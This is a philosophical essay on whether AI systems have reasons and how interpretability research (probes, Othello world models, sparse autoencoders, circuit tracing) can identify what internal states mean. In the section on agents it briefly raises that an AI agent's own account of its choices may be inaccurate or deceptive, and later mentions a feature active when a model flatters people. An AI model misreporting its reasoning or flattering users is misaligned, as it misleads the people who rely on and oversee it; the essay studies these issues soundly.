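Suppose the loan officer tells a customer that he refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and the next week an old friend applies with debts just as large. The officer now has to refuse him too or explain the exception to his colleagues. His stated reason has made him more predictable, even if he partly made it up. By contrast, when LIME fits its simple formula to a network's outputs and gives debt the largest weight, the network doesn't change, so it will score the next applicant as it would have without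 the explanation.

This is a good answer to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, because it shows how people can become easier to understand without anyone looking inside them, though how much easier depends on the circumstances. An officer who wants to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods can cite debt every time and won't be caught as long as nobody compares his files. A bank can also hold a model to an explanation from outside, by publishing the factors that are supposed to count, testing the model against them and retraining it when it departs from them. The explanation then constrains the model indirectly, through the bank's staff, which may be enough for an applicant who only wants the same treatment as everyone else.

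In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that explainable AI can provide reasons that publicly justify an opaque system's outputs. Scientists who use such a system remain uncertain about what determined its output, but Peters points out that inductive conclusions can also be wrong in research done entirely by humans.

### A manager who disagrees with the system

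Baum and colleagues approach reasons through a problem about blame. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important post, and April, a Black woman, applies. Herbert is to blame if he excludes her because of her race and sex, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a fully automated system excludes her on those grounds. The developers may have had no way to foresee that output, and nobody at the company made the decision. Baum and colleagues would therefore often leave the final decision to a person. But Herbert can't be responsible for *discriminating* against April if he follows a recommendation in good faith and has no way of knowing that it rests on her race.

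Herbert's position is worse if he and the system disagree. He has gone through the applications himself and counts April among the best three because she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system, which a trustworthy organisation has accredited, puts her in the top ten but not the top three. It may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, namely that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so choosing either ranking would be arbitrary. He could compare track records, but his may be as good as the system's, and it is often hard to establish how well anyone has picked the best applicant from a pool.

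If two colleagues disagreed like this, they would compare reasons. They might find that they disagree about a fact, for instance because Herbert wrongly believes that April has more experience than the others, or that they agree on the facts but disagree about what these count for. Baum and colleagues give an example of the second kind of disagreement. April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and Herbert and the system both have this information. Both treat the bribe as a *disabler*, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason, because a bought place at Yale is no evidence of talent. But the system also counts the bribe against April, as a sign of poor moral character, while Herbert, who has few scruples, counts it in her favour because a rich and well-connected family could help the company.

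A formula shows how much hangs on such roles. Let Yale and bribe each be 1 or 0, and suppose that the system recommends anyone who scores at least 1:

score = 2·max(0, Yale − bribe) − bribe + other merits

The bribe here cancels the two points for Yale and costs one more. With other merits at 0, April scores −1, and without the bribe she would have scored 2. Now compare a system in which Yale keeps its full value and the bribe simply outweighs it:

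score = 2·Yale − 3·bribe + other merits

April again scores −1 and would have scored 2 without the bribe. "If her mother had not bribed the school, the system would have recommended April" is therefore true of both systems, so Herbert can't use it to tell which one he is dealing with. This is why Baum and colleagues prefer reason explanations to counterfactual ones. Further trials would distinguish the systems. For example, an applicant who didn't go to Yale, whose mother bribed a school anyway, and whose other merits come to 3 would score 2 on the first formula and 0 on the second. A fact's role can therefore be a real feature of a system that people can discover, though a single counterfactual may not reveal it.

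### Information that plays the right role

Baum and colleagues agree that a motivating reason must favour the action from the agent's perspective, but they don't require the agent to be aware of anything. For them, a system's motivating reasons are the information that plays a certain role in determining its output. Such a reason can be false, as when an applicant's file contains an error, or bad, as when snow is the reason for labelling an image "wolf", and it is useful for Herbert to know about either kind. They allow an explanation to leave out some of the information that contributed, because explanations of human action rarely list everything, but they require that whatever it cites really contributed and is not a confabulation.

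They then consider three possible obstacles. A system might have no decision process in the relevant sense, much as people can ride a bicycle without reasoning about balance. It might have one that nobody can access, because the process is spread over many neurons and no single neuron represents a reason. Or people might be able to access the process but not understand it, because it has too many dimensions or uses concepts too unlike ours.

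Their main reply is that explanations of human action face similar problems and are still useful. What goes on in a person's brain is also far more complex than an explanation like "she wanted the job", and people from different cultures may have different concepts. Researchers can approximate a complex process with a simpler one, as LIME does, and build the simpler system so that it makes sense to attribute reasons to it. If the original system has no decision process, researchers can still interpret its systematic behaviour from outside.

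This is persuasive about complexity but much less so about systems without a decision process. If no process exists, an explanation that researchers construct from outside can't describe one, and it is hard to see how such an explanation would differ from the confabulations that Baum and colleagues rule out. They respond in a footnote by suggesting that a system reasons, in a deflationary sense, if it is disposed to give certain recommendations when certain information is available. But every system with systematic outputs meets that condition, including the two formulas for April, so on this definition the obstacle could never have arisen.

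Attributing reasons to a simpler stand-in also has a weakness. A researcher who varied only the bribe in April's application could fit either formula to the results perfectly. If she chose the wrong one, she would tell Herbert that the bribe merely outweighed the degree when the bribe had cancelled it.

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers pose a harder problem for the functional account. If the position of the stockings helped to determine their choice, it seems to be information that played a role in producing an output, yet it was not their reason. Baum and colleagues therefore need a narrower role than "helped to determine the output". They could say that a reason must play its role in deliberation for people, and in the calculation of the score for a hiring system. But then everything that affects the score would be a reason, so a network could not be biased by something that isn't its reason,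 as the shoppers were, and we could not say that the snow merely biased the wolf classifier.

### Graff's dilemma

Graff divides theories of motivating reasons into two families. Causal and dispositional theories, such as Davidson's early account and Ryle's, explain these reasons in terms of the states or tendencies that lead someone to act. Interpretative theories, of which Anscombe's is a natural example, explain them in terms of how the action makes sense from the agent's point of view. Graff argues that machine learning models don't meet the conditions of either family.

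He argues, against the causal and dispositional theories, that acting for a reason requires a normative attitude, which means taking something to count in favour of what one does. He finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.

Baum and colleagues reject the first step, or at least weaken the attitude until a formula can have it. The stockings example suggests that Graff is right to require more. His second step is a challenge, not a proof, so it matters whether anyone can meet it. Training is one possible answer, since an algorithm corrects the network whenever it gives debt too little weight. This gives *people* a standard by which to call the network's outputs wrong, but once training ends, the network has no means of applying that standard to itself. A loan officer who takes debt to count against an applicant can reconsider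 when he learns that the debt is a mortgage on a valuable house. A scoring network will subtract the same amount as before unless the value of the house is among its inputs. Taking something as a reason may involve more than the capacity to reconsider, but that capacity is a large part of what separates the attitude from a mere push towards one output, and a scoring network of this kind lacks it.

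According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. He holds that black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet neither requirement.

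Suppose an attribution method indicates that April's postcode lowered her rank. Herbert will want to know what is wrong with her postcode. If a colleague had ranked her, the colleague could explain that the commute is two hours each way, or be unable to answer, which would also be informative. The attribution method provides only a number. A developer might find that past employees from that area left the company early, but that would explain how the postcode got its weight in the model.

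Graff's first requirement seems less secure when the output is a prediction. The question "Why does snow count in favour of 'wolf'?" has an answer of the right kind, because snow and wolves appeared together in the photographs on which the developers trained the classifier. That is evidence, even if it is poor, and evidence is what counts in favour of a belief. The classifier no longer has access to those photographs when it labels a new one, but people also hold on to beliefs after forgetting the evidence for them. However, we can't identify any sense in which the classifier *saw* the snow as evidence, so the argument must rely on the second requirement.

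That requirement fits classifiers well, since Zerilli himself found little to say about what a risk tool wants, but it doesn't fit every opaque system. An expert can say that a neural-network chess program moved its knight to protect the queen, that it protected the queen because losing her would probably lose the game, and that it plays to win. Each answer makes sense of the one before, and together they help to predict the next move. Dennett would say that the program therefore has reasons. Graff can reply that the expert is describing what is good about the move, not what the program saw in it. But then he is asking for more than a recognisable concern, something that begins to look like the normative attitude of the causal theories again.

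Whether a system has reasons therefore depends less on its opacity than the terms "black box" and "explainable AI" suggest. The two formulas for April are completely transparent, but the case for saying that they have reasons is no stronger than it is for a deep network that ranks job applicants. *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's dissertation from March 2026, makes the same point about systems that compute with the structure of reasons. It develops a logic in which reasons have numerical weights that add up, and sketches how a system could learn those weights by the method that trains neural networks. Graff evidently thinks that a machine can do this with moral reasons, but he denies that it would have any as a result.

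### Agents that people can argue with

Zerilli wrote about systems that return a score or a recommendation, as did Baum and colleagues. Many systems in use in 2026 are agents, in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading documents, writing messages and changing its approach. The two halves of Graff's dilemma do not apply equally strongly to agents.

Suppose Herbert's company gives such an agent the applications and asks for three candidates who are likely to stay for several years. The agent leaves April out and writes that people with her record tend to move on quickly. Herbert then tells it the job will last only six months. If the agent puts April back on the list, it passes a test much like the one Anscombe set for the man at the pump. A scoring network that learned from the records of people who left early would keep giving April a low score until someone retrained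 it, whereas an agent can use the correction mid-task because the correction is more text for it to process.

Herbert can also ask the agent why a short stay would matter, and it will answer, so people can now put a normative why-question to the system. But Graff requires *accurate* answers, and a fluent answer may not be accurate. Zerilli assumed good faith because he thought supervised networks were too simple to have deceptive motives. We can't assume it with an agent that writes its own account of what it did, because the account is another output, and its causes may be quite different from those of the shortlist.

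The causal half of the dilemma is also harder for Graff here. A person who treats debt as a reason for caution does so when lending money, choosing a business partner and advising a sister. In a scoring network, the weight on debt affects only one number. A language model can apply the same consideration to many tasks, give it up after a good objection and keep it after a bad one. A disposition of that kind would partly amount to taking a consideration to count in favour of an action. An agent that gave way to every objection would not have this disposition, so researchers would have to test whether the model responds differently to good and bad objections. They would also have to find out whether one internal state causes the various uses or whether each has a separate cause.

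Graff has a broader argument that covers these systems. On the account he favours, which he takes from Wittgenstein, having moral reasons depends on sharing in a human "form of life", and no existing or foreseeable AI system does so. The agent's concern with how long people stay seems thin by this standard, because it came from an instruction and a different instruction would have replaced it. Employees also adopt their company's aims, but they have rent to pay and colleagues to face, and there are things they would refuse to do for any employer. Still, Graff's argument is about *moral* reasons. A share in human life is more plausibly needed to grasp cruelty than to treat a six-month contract as a reason to stop worrying about staff turnover.

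Another doubt is whether AI systems can act at all. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), Eva Schmidt, a co-author of the paper about Herbert, cites Helen Steward's view that human actions exercise two-way powers. Someone at an open fridge can take the apple juice or leave it, whereas a glass that is struck hard enough breaks. Schmidt finds it plausible that current AI systems lack such powers. Random variation in a language model's output doesn't amount to a two-way power, just as a die doesn't choose how it lands. If only things with two-way powers can act, and only things that act have reasons for action, then the agent has no such reasons.

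Schmidt evidently doesn't accept all of that argument. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, hold that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. Their 2022 paper suggests how the argument might go from there: a hiring system that works well responds reliably, across many situations and not by luck, to the facts that make someone a good candidate, and those facts are normative reasons. Schmidt presented the work at a Utrecht University workshop in March 2026. According to the workshop programme, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), she and her co-authors claimed that such explanations can be faithful descriptions of what drives the outputs and not just convenient fictions.

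Any published version of the argument from good performance will need to close the gap between responding to a fact that is a reason and responding to it *as* a reason. A thermostat responds reliably to the cold, and the cold is a reason to turn on the heating, but few people would say that the thermostat turns it on for that reason. For hiring software that produces a ranking, nothing seems to close the gap, and Graff's conclusion stands. It is an open question whether anything closes it for agents that revise their choices when their aims change or when someone objects, and the answer depends partly on what goes on inside them. At the same workshop, Jan Broersen of Utrecht University argued that language models generate their behaviour without deliberative agency, and that this spares them some of the most harmful human biases. If he is right, even a sensible reply to Herbert would not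 be evidence that the agent had weighed anything.

### Explanations without motivating reasons

If a system has no motivating reasons, we can ask for normative ones instead. Critics have long complained that many explanation methods produce after-the-fact rationalisations, and some philosophers would rather have the people who deploy a system show that its decisions are justifiable. Herbert's company would then have to give reasons for ranking April fourth, whatever the software calculated. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* supports this view with the strong claim that, in medicine, knowing how an algorithm reached a decision helps to justify it only by coincidence.

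That seems right in one direction, since a patient who can follow every step of a simple risk formula still doesn't know whether she should accept its advice. But learning how the algorithm works can undermine a justification. "The lesion looks malignant" stops being a good ground for surgery once we learn that the classifier responded to a ruler in the photograph. April's case shows more plainly that justification can't replace explanation. She needs to know what produced the ranking, because if the system marked her down for her race, she has suffered discrimination even if the company could have given a sound argument for preferring three other candidates.

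Graff recommends causal explanation for this purpose. It can cite the race field in April's file, or an internal state that depends on it, without implying that the system considered either one a reason. He thinks that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on these systems too much. A manager who hears that the software "had its reasons", for example, may assume that it also considered the obvious objections. A network's complexity need not rule out causal explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defend their claim about complexity for four standard models of scientific explanation, including two that cite causes or mechanisms.

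Even if Páez is right that a network's numbers don't literally cause one another, people can still explain the model as a mathematical function, because mathematicians explain things without citing causes. For example, no applicant whose debt equals or exceeds her income can get a loan from the small lending network with h1 and h2. Her h1 is 0, so her score is −2·h2, which is never above 0, and the lender requires 1. This one argument explains every such refusal, and people can verify it without running the network or measuring anything.

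On this view, the interventions that produced causal explanations earlier look odd. Given an income of 5 and a debt of 3, h2 has to be 1, just as 7 has to be prime, and the function contains no case where the same applicant has an h2 of 0. But the lender's network is also a program on a physical machine, so an engineer can overwrite the stored value of h2 and watch the score change. Similarly, we can explain why a pocket calculator displays 4 by the fact that 2 + 2 is 4 or by the current flowing through its circuits, though only the second kind of explanation helps if the calculator is broken. We don't need to choose one kind for all purposes. A regulator would often find a proof about a whole class of applicants more useful than a list of interventions on single cases, but such proofs are much harder to produce for networks with billions of weights.

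Neither kind of explanation mentions anything that the system took to favour its output, and both can treat the output as just a number. Herbert, however, reads it as "April is not among the best three candidates", which is a claim about her that may be false. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers whether explainable AI should be modelled on people's motivating reasons or their explanatory ones, and points out that before we can ask a system for its reason for saying something, we have to know exactly what it said.

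## Can an internal state mean something?

A loan officer who refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt has a thought about that debt. An internal state of a machine could carry a reason in the same way only if it also had content, that is, if it were about something. Chalmers proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability for finding such content. It aims to explain AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case.

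### Why concepts are not enough

Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for patterns of activation that represent concepts, such as one that appears whenever a text mentions Paris. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts leaves out what we most need to know. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we still wouldn't know the system's attitude to it. Suppose a lender's system represents that members of a certain group are often denied loans. This may be an accurate observation about the credit market if it is something like a belief, but if it is a goal, the system discriminates.

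Chalmers sets the challenge of thought logging, which means building a second system that takes in the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in Spain, and so on without end. A logger could record only the judgements active at the time. Chalmers locates these in a network's activations and locates standing beliefs, like those people keep while asleep, in its weights.

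Reason logging would add links between the entries. In the chess log, a link would run from the goal of winning and the judgement about f8 to the goal of moving there. Chalmers would draw a link wherever an earlier attitude plays a substantial role in forming a later one. This criterion is close to Davidson's early account of reasons, and the case of the climber is a problem for both. One of a chess program's states could affect another by some accident of the arithmetic, without being a reason for it.

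### Lewis's problem

Chalmers takes the underlying problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. Lewis wrote that we have to "solve for the rest" from the physical facts. Davidson had set a similar problem a year earlier, but he let the interpreter use only behaviour, while Lewis also allowed facts about the brain.

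Lewis did not intend this as a practical task, since nobody knows that much about a brain. Engineers come much closer with an artificial network, because they can print every weight and activation and rerun the system under any conditions they like. But they lack a theory for deriving attitudes from those numbers. Chalmers acknowledges that no complete theory of this kind exists and that it isn't obvious there could be one, though he expects at least partial theories.

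### Information and use

According to Chalmers, theories of mental content mostly rely on two principles. By the information principle, a state is about whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge with a certain slant comes into view, so they represent edges with that slant. By the use principle, what a state is about depends on its effects. If amplifying a pattern in a network makes the network produce text about cats, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats.

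The label "excessive debt" for h2 in the small lending network uses both principles. "Debt" comes from what raises h2, and "excessive" comes from h2's effect on the score.

The principles can also conflict, as with the classifier that labelled huskies as wolves because of the snow in the background. By the information principle, the state that responded to snow meant "snow", so it was correct about a husky photographed in snow. By the use principle, the same state meant something like "wolf", because that was the label it led to, so it was wrong about the husky. Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open. Theories of content therefore increasingly combine the two.

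### The Othello network

The best-known test case is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares, such as C5, in the order of play, with no rules or information about a board. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was just 0.02% after training without the games that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games.

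To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Each probe classified a given square as empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, whereas probes of the same kind on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. This comparison is essential because the moves played so far determine the board completely, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the board from a raw transcript. The probes showed that training had put this information into a form that a small classifier could read.

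Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used its information about the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the predictions depended on the same state that carried the information about the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to discovering that a creature calling out legal moves also has a grid of two kinds of seeds showing the exact position. Anyone who found the grid would conclude that the creature was keeping track of the game.

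A state with content should also be able to be wrong. Researchers who traced part of the computation found a neuron that responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong because one of the discs belongs to the player, and later layers then correct the record. The network seems to work out the board from many local rules like this one rather than a single general procedure.

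### What later work found

Li and colleagues had concluded that the network's record of the board was not linear, meaning that no weighted sum of activations would reveal it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a weighted sum was enough once the labels were changed. Linear probes for black and white correctly classified 75% of squares, while probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, correctly classified 99.6%. The researchers could then change a disc's owner in the network's record by adding the right vector to the activations. The network linearly encodes discs by player rather than by colour, though the old labels were not false, since "mine" means black whenever it is black's turn.

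Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board doesn't account for every prediction. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Changing the internal board at that stage still changed the predictions. An internal state can therefore have content and influence an output without fully explaining it.

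Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a stricter test. Different openings can lead to the same position, and a network that works from the position should allow the same continuations after each of them. The network that learned from random games scored 0.98 out of 1, but another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0. The championship network's score could be due to its learning to predict expert moves, which may depend on how the game reached a position, but this wouldn't explain illegal moves. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves at random with other legal ones, 97% of the random-games network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's. Yet probes had read the board from the championship network with under 10% error. Evidently, probes can decode a state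 fairly well even if it doesn't track the board in unfamiliar games.

A further question is how the network keeps track of which disc is on which square, which is a small version of the problem with "kill humans". Suppose a network represented a position by adding up one vector for each square and each owner involved. "Mine on C5, yours on D6" and "yours on C5, mine on D6" would then produce the same total. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each square's vector *r* by its owner's vector *f* before adding:

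B = r(C5)·f(owner of C5)ᵀ + r(D6)·f(owner of D6)ᵀ

If the squares C5 and D6 have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "mine" and "yours" have the same two vectors, the first position gives a table B with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two are no longer confused. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with this structure. It read the board with 99% accuracy and used 58% as many parameters as separate probes for each combination of square and owner. Changing discs through this structure also changed the predictions correctly, but so did changing them through the separate probes, so we can't tell from the interventions which description the network's own computation follows.

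Evidence can also show that a network's states carry information without showing that the network uses it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell a disc placed on an occupied square from one that trapped nothing. They leave to future work whether changing these states would change what the network does.

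### Facts outside the network

Suppose a town's flood office uses the lender's three formulas, with pumping capacity in place of income and rainfall in place of debt, and issues a warning whenever the score is below 1. On a day with capacity 5 and rainfall 3, h2 is 1 and the score is 0, as for the refused applicant. The two networks have the same weights and activations, but h2 concerns debt in the lender's network and rain in the flood office's, and nobody could discover this difference by studying the networks alone.

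Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a view of this kind in *Making AI Intelligible*. They are externalists about AI content, meaning they think facts outside a system determine what its states are about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic case for externalism by imagining a planet where the seas contain a different chemical that seems just like water. People there could be just like us on the inside, but their word "water" would refer to that chemical, not H₂O.

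Cappelen and Dever's example is SmartCredit, a fictional neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the network's layers of arithmetic don't explain it. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the number gets its meaning from the network's causal history. Programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, until its outputs came close to those scores. An advantage of this view is that the output can be about creditworthiness and still be wrong about Lucie. If the output meant only what it correlated with, a network whose scores tracked applicants' taste in films would be giving correct scores for their taste in films.

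The meaning of the Othello network's states also depends on outside facts, in this case how people name the squares when they record games. If we rotate the board 180 degrees, the four starting discs look the same, and the four opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, trade places with one another. So if everyone had named the squares from the opposite corner, the list of legal games would have been identical, and the same training could have produced the same network. The state that now stands for a disc on C5 would then have stood for a disc on the opposite square.

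Externalism is compatible with explaining an output by an internal state. Davidson pointed out that a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn is still on the skin. Likewise, h2 is about debt only because of what the bank feeds in, but it is still inside the lender's network. Externalism does rule out determining a state's content from the weights alone, without knowing where the inputs come from. Li and colleagues did not attempt this, since they used the true boards to train their probes.

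A harder worry is that an explanation seems not to need the content of an internal state if h2 lowers the score in the same way whether it concerns debt or rain. Mentioning debt is useful to the applicant because she can learn from "the network registered a debt of 3" that paying some of it off can change the decision, which she can't learn from "h2 was 1". The fuller explanation covers how her finances led to the refusal, and the network is only the last part of that process.

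Chalmers also thinks interpreters can accommodate externalism. They can include facts about the environment among their data, or use only narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. For most purposes, he says, "the clear liquid around here" explains as much as "water" does. Narrow content would not help with the flood office, though, because nothing inside either network distinguishes rain from money. Language models have far more internal structure for interpreters to use. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks they can at least represent the world's structure and arguably inherit meanings from the human language they use.

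### Does any one state hold a belief?

Lucie also points to a single neuron, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that output means about her. The bank replies that only the network as a whole means anything. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used a similar view of networks to argue that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then people have no beliefs.

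Their argument starts from the common-sense assumption that beliefs are separate states which have content and cause things. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either belief or both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used. Davidson made the same assumption about people with two reasons for one action.

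Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. It also answered correctly that cats have legs, though it had not been trained on that sentence. But each answer depended on many of the weights at once, and each weight contributed to answers about many sentences. They concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence had played a role in an answer. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. In a traditional model of memory, this would have added one item and left the rest unchanged. Instead, the two networks' weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second network held the new sentence. Both networks had the information that dogs have fur, but their units and weights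 had nothing in common that could be used in a law about everything with that belief.

Critics objected that such tiny networks are poor models of human memory. Ramsey and colleagues answered that their claim was conditional, so it would hold even if the networks turned out to be the wrong model. Others dispute the inference from the networks to the absence of beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that a theory can fail to support our ordinary ideas without refuting them, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs. According to Bogdan (2015), everyday talk of beliefs is a practice of sharing information about one another and doesn't assume any particular design of the mind.

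These two replies may defend the existence of beliefs, but they don't help someone who wants to know which of two beliefs led to an output. On Bogdan's view, we could still say that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, even if nothing in his brain distinguished that from relying on his belief about the hotel. A reply from the philosopher Andy Clark would help. He suggested that meaningful groupings may appear when we look at patterns of activation across the hidden units rather than at single units or weights.

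The Othello network supports Clark's suggestion. Its knowledge of the game is spread over its weights, but after each move its activations contain a separable state for each square. Researchers can change one square's state without changing the others, and the network's predictions change to match. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the disc on C5 affected a prediction. The Clouseau question was also about which beliefs were active in one inference, and it could have a definite answer even for a system that stored all its knowledge together.

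Stored beliefs are more difficult. Chalmers discusses a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the original ones at different layers to see which brought back the answer "Paris". After they retrained a middle layer, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. We would expect someone who believed the tower was in Rome to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited model did not, even though the edit looks like a change to a single belief.

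Sparse autoencoders have since let researchers search for features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one with 34 million entries, about a hundred of them active at a time, on their model Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The entry meets both the information test and the use test, and it shows that a trained network can contain separate, meaningful states even where its individual units have no clear meaning.

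The features only partly answer Ramsey and colleagues, because they mostly correspond to concepts. "Dogs" and "fur" might each have a feature, but the belief that dogs have fur requires something to join them, and Chalmers thinks there can't be a separate feature for every proposition. Just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, and Claude itself interpreted them. The method also misses features. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in the Othello network. Linear probes read nearly every square of the same board correctly, so a feature that a sparse autoencoder misses may still be there.

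### Beliefs and goals without minds

One objection is that machines can't believe or want anything because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids this dispute by widening the idea of an attitude. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he counts these states as *generalised* propositional attitudes. Researchers can then study what a system represents and aims at without first deciding whether it has a mind. This approach is sensible, but attitudes this easy to have bring a system no closer to reasons in Graff's sense.

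Others object that attitudes are unnecessary, since the algorithm already determines every output. Chalmers agrees that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but it may be too long for people to follow and can miss patterns that a short description of goals and beliefs would capture. He also accepts that machine psychology may be very unlike ours, but he expects at least one principle to carry over: a system with a goal tends to do what it believes will achieve it. Another objection is that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers answers that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no stable belief on the matter.

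The largest gap in the programme concerns goals. Researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe, and they can look up the position on an Othello board but not a system's goals. The way internal states affect behaviour offers some clues. Li and colleagues changed the network's record of each square in turn and measured how much this affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that affected the prediction were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also affected it. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player might guess the random-games network's goal from its pattern.

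But a network can reliably produce legal moves without any internal state that represents legality as a goal. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a feature that Anthropic's researchers labelled "sycophancy". The feature is active when the model flatters people, but a flatterer doesn't need to have the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering anyone.

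## Methods that look for reasons and reasoning steps inside a network

If a "sycophancy" feature is active while a model flatters someone, we still don't know what part it plays in producing the flattery. Researchers have two different ways of finding out. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) calculate how strongly each neuron counts for or against a proposition such as "this image shows a 3". Researchers at Anthropic use circuit tracing to follow the influence of one feature on another from the prompt to the output.

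### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb offer their method as a first step in Chalmers's programme. They deal only with epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something rather than to do it. Dark clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain, and a weather forecast may be another. On their account, such reasons resemble physical forces. Each pushes belief in some direction with a certain strength, and we can add them up. Leitgeb turned this idea into axioms that settle everything except the unit in which strength is measured.

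The interpreter first chooses a finite set of possible worlds, meaning situations in which someone could use the network. For a lender's network, each world could be one applicant. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the applicant rents her home" is the set of applicants who rent. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations, one for each world.

The neuron h2 in the small lending network is 0 for debts up to 2 and rises with the debt after that. Suppose our worlds are four equally likely applicants with debts of 4, 4, 2 and 1. The reasons vector of h2 is then (2, 2, 0, 0). Let A be the proposition that the applicant owes more than 3. A is true of the first two applicants, so its probability is 0.5.

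To update by this vector, we multiply the probability of each world by exp(x), where x is the neuron's activation in that world and exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x. We then rescale the results so that they add up to 1 again:

new P(A) = [sum of exp(x)·P(w) over the worlds w in A] / [sum of exp(x)·P(w) over all worlds w]

Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the new probability of A is 14.78/16.78, or about 0.88. The strength with which the neuron supports A depends on how far the odds have moved, where the odds are the probability of A divided by the probability that A is false:

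strength = ½ · log(new odds of A / old odds of A)

The odds rose from 1 to 7.39. The natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and half of that is 1, so h2 supports A with strength 1. Because of the factor of one half, a neuron that is 1 in every world where A is true and −1 in all the others also has strength 1. A negative strength means the neuron counts against A.

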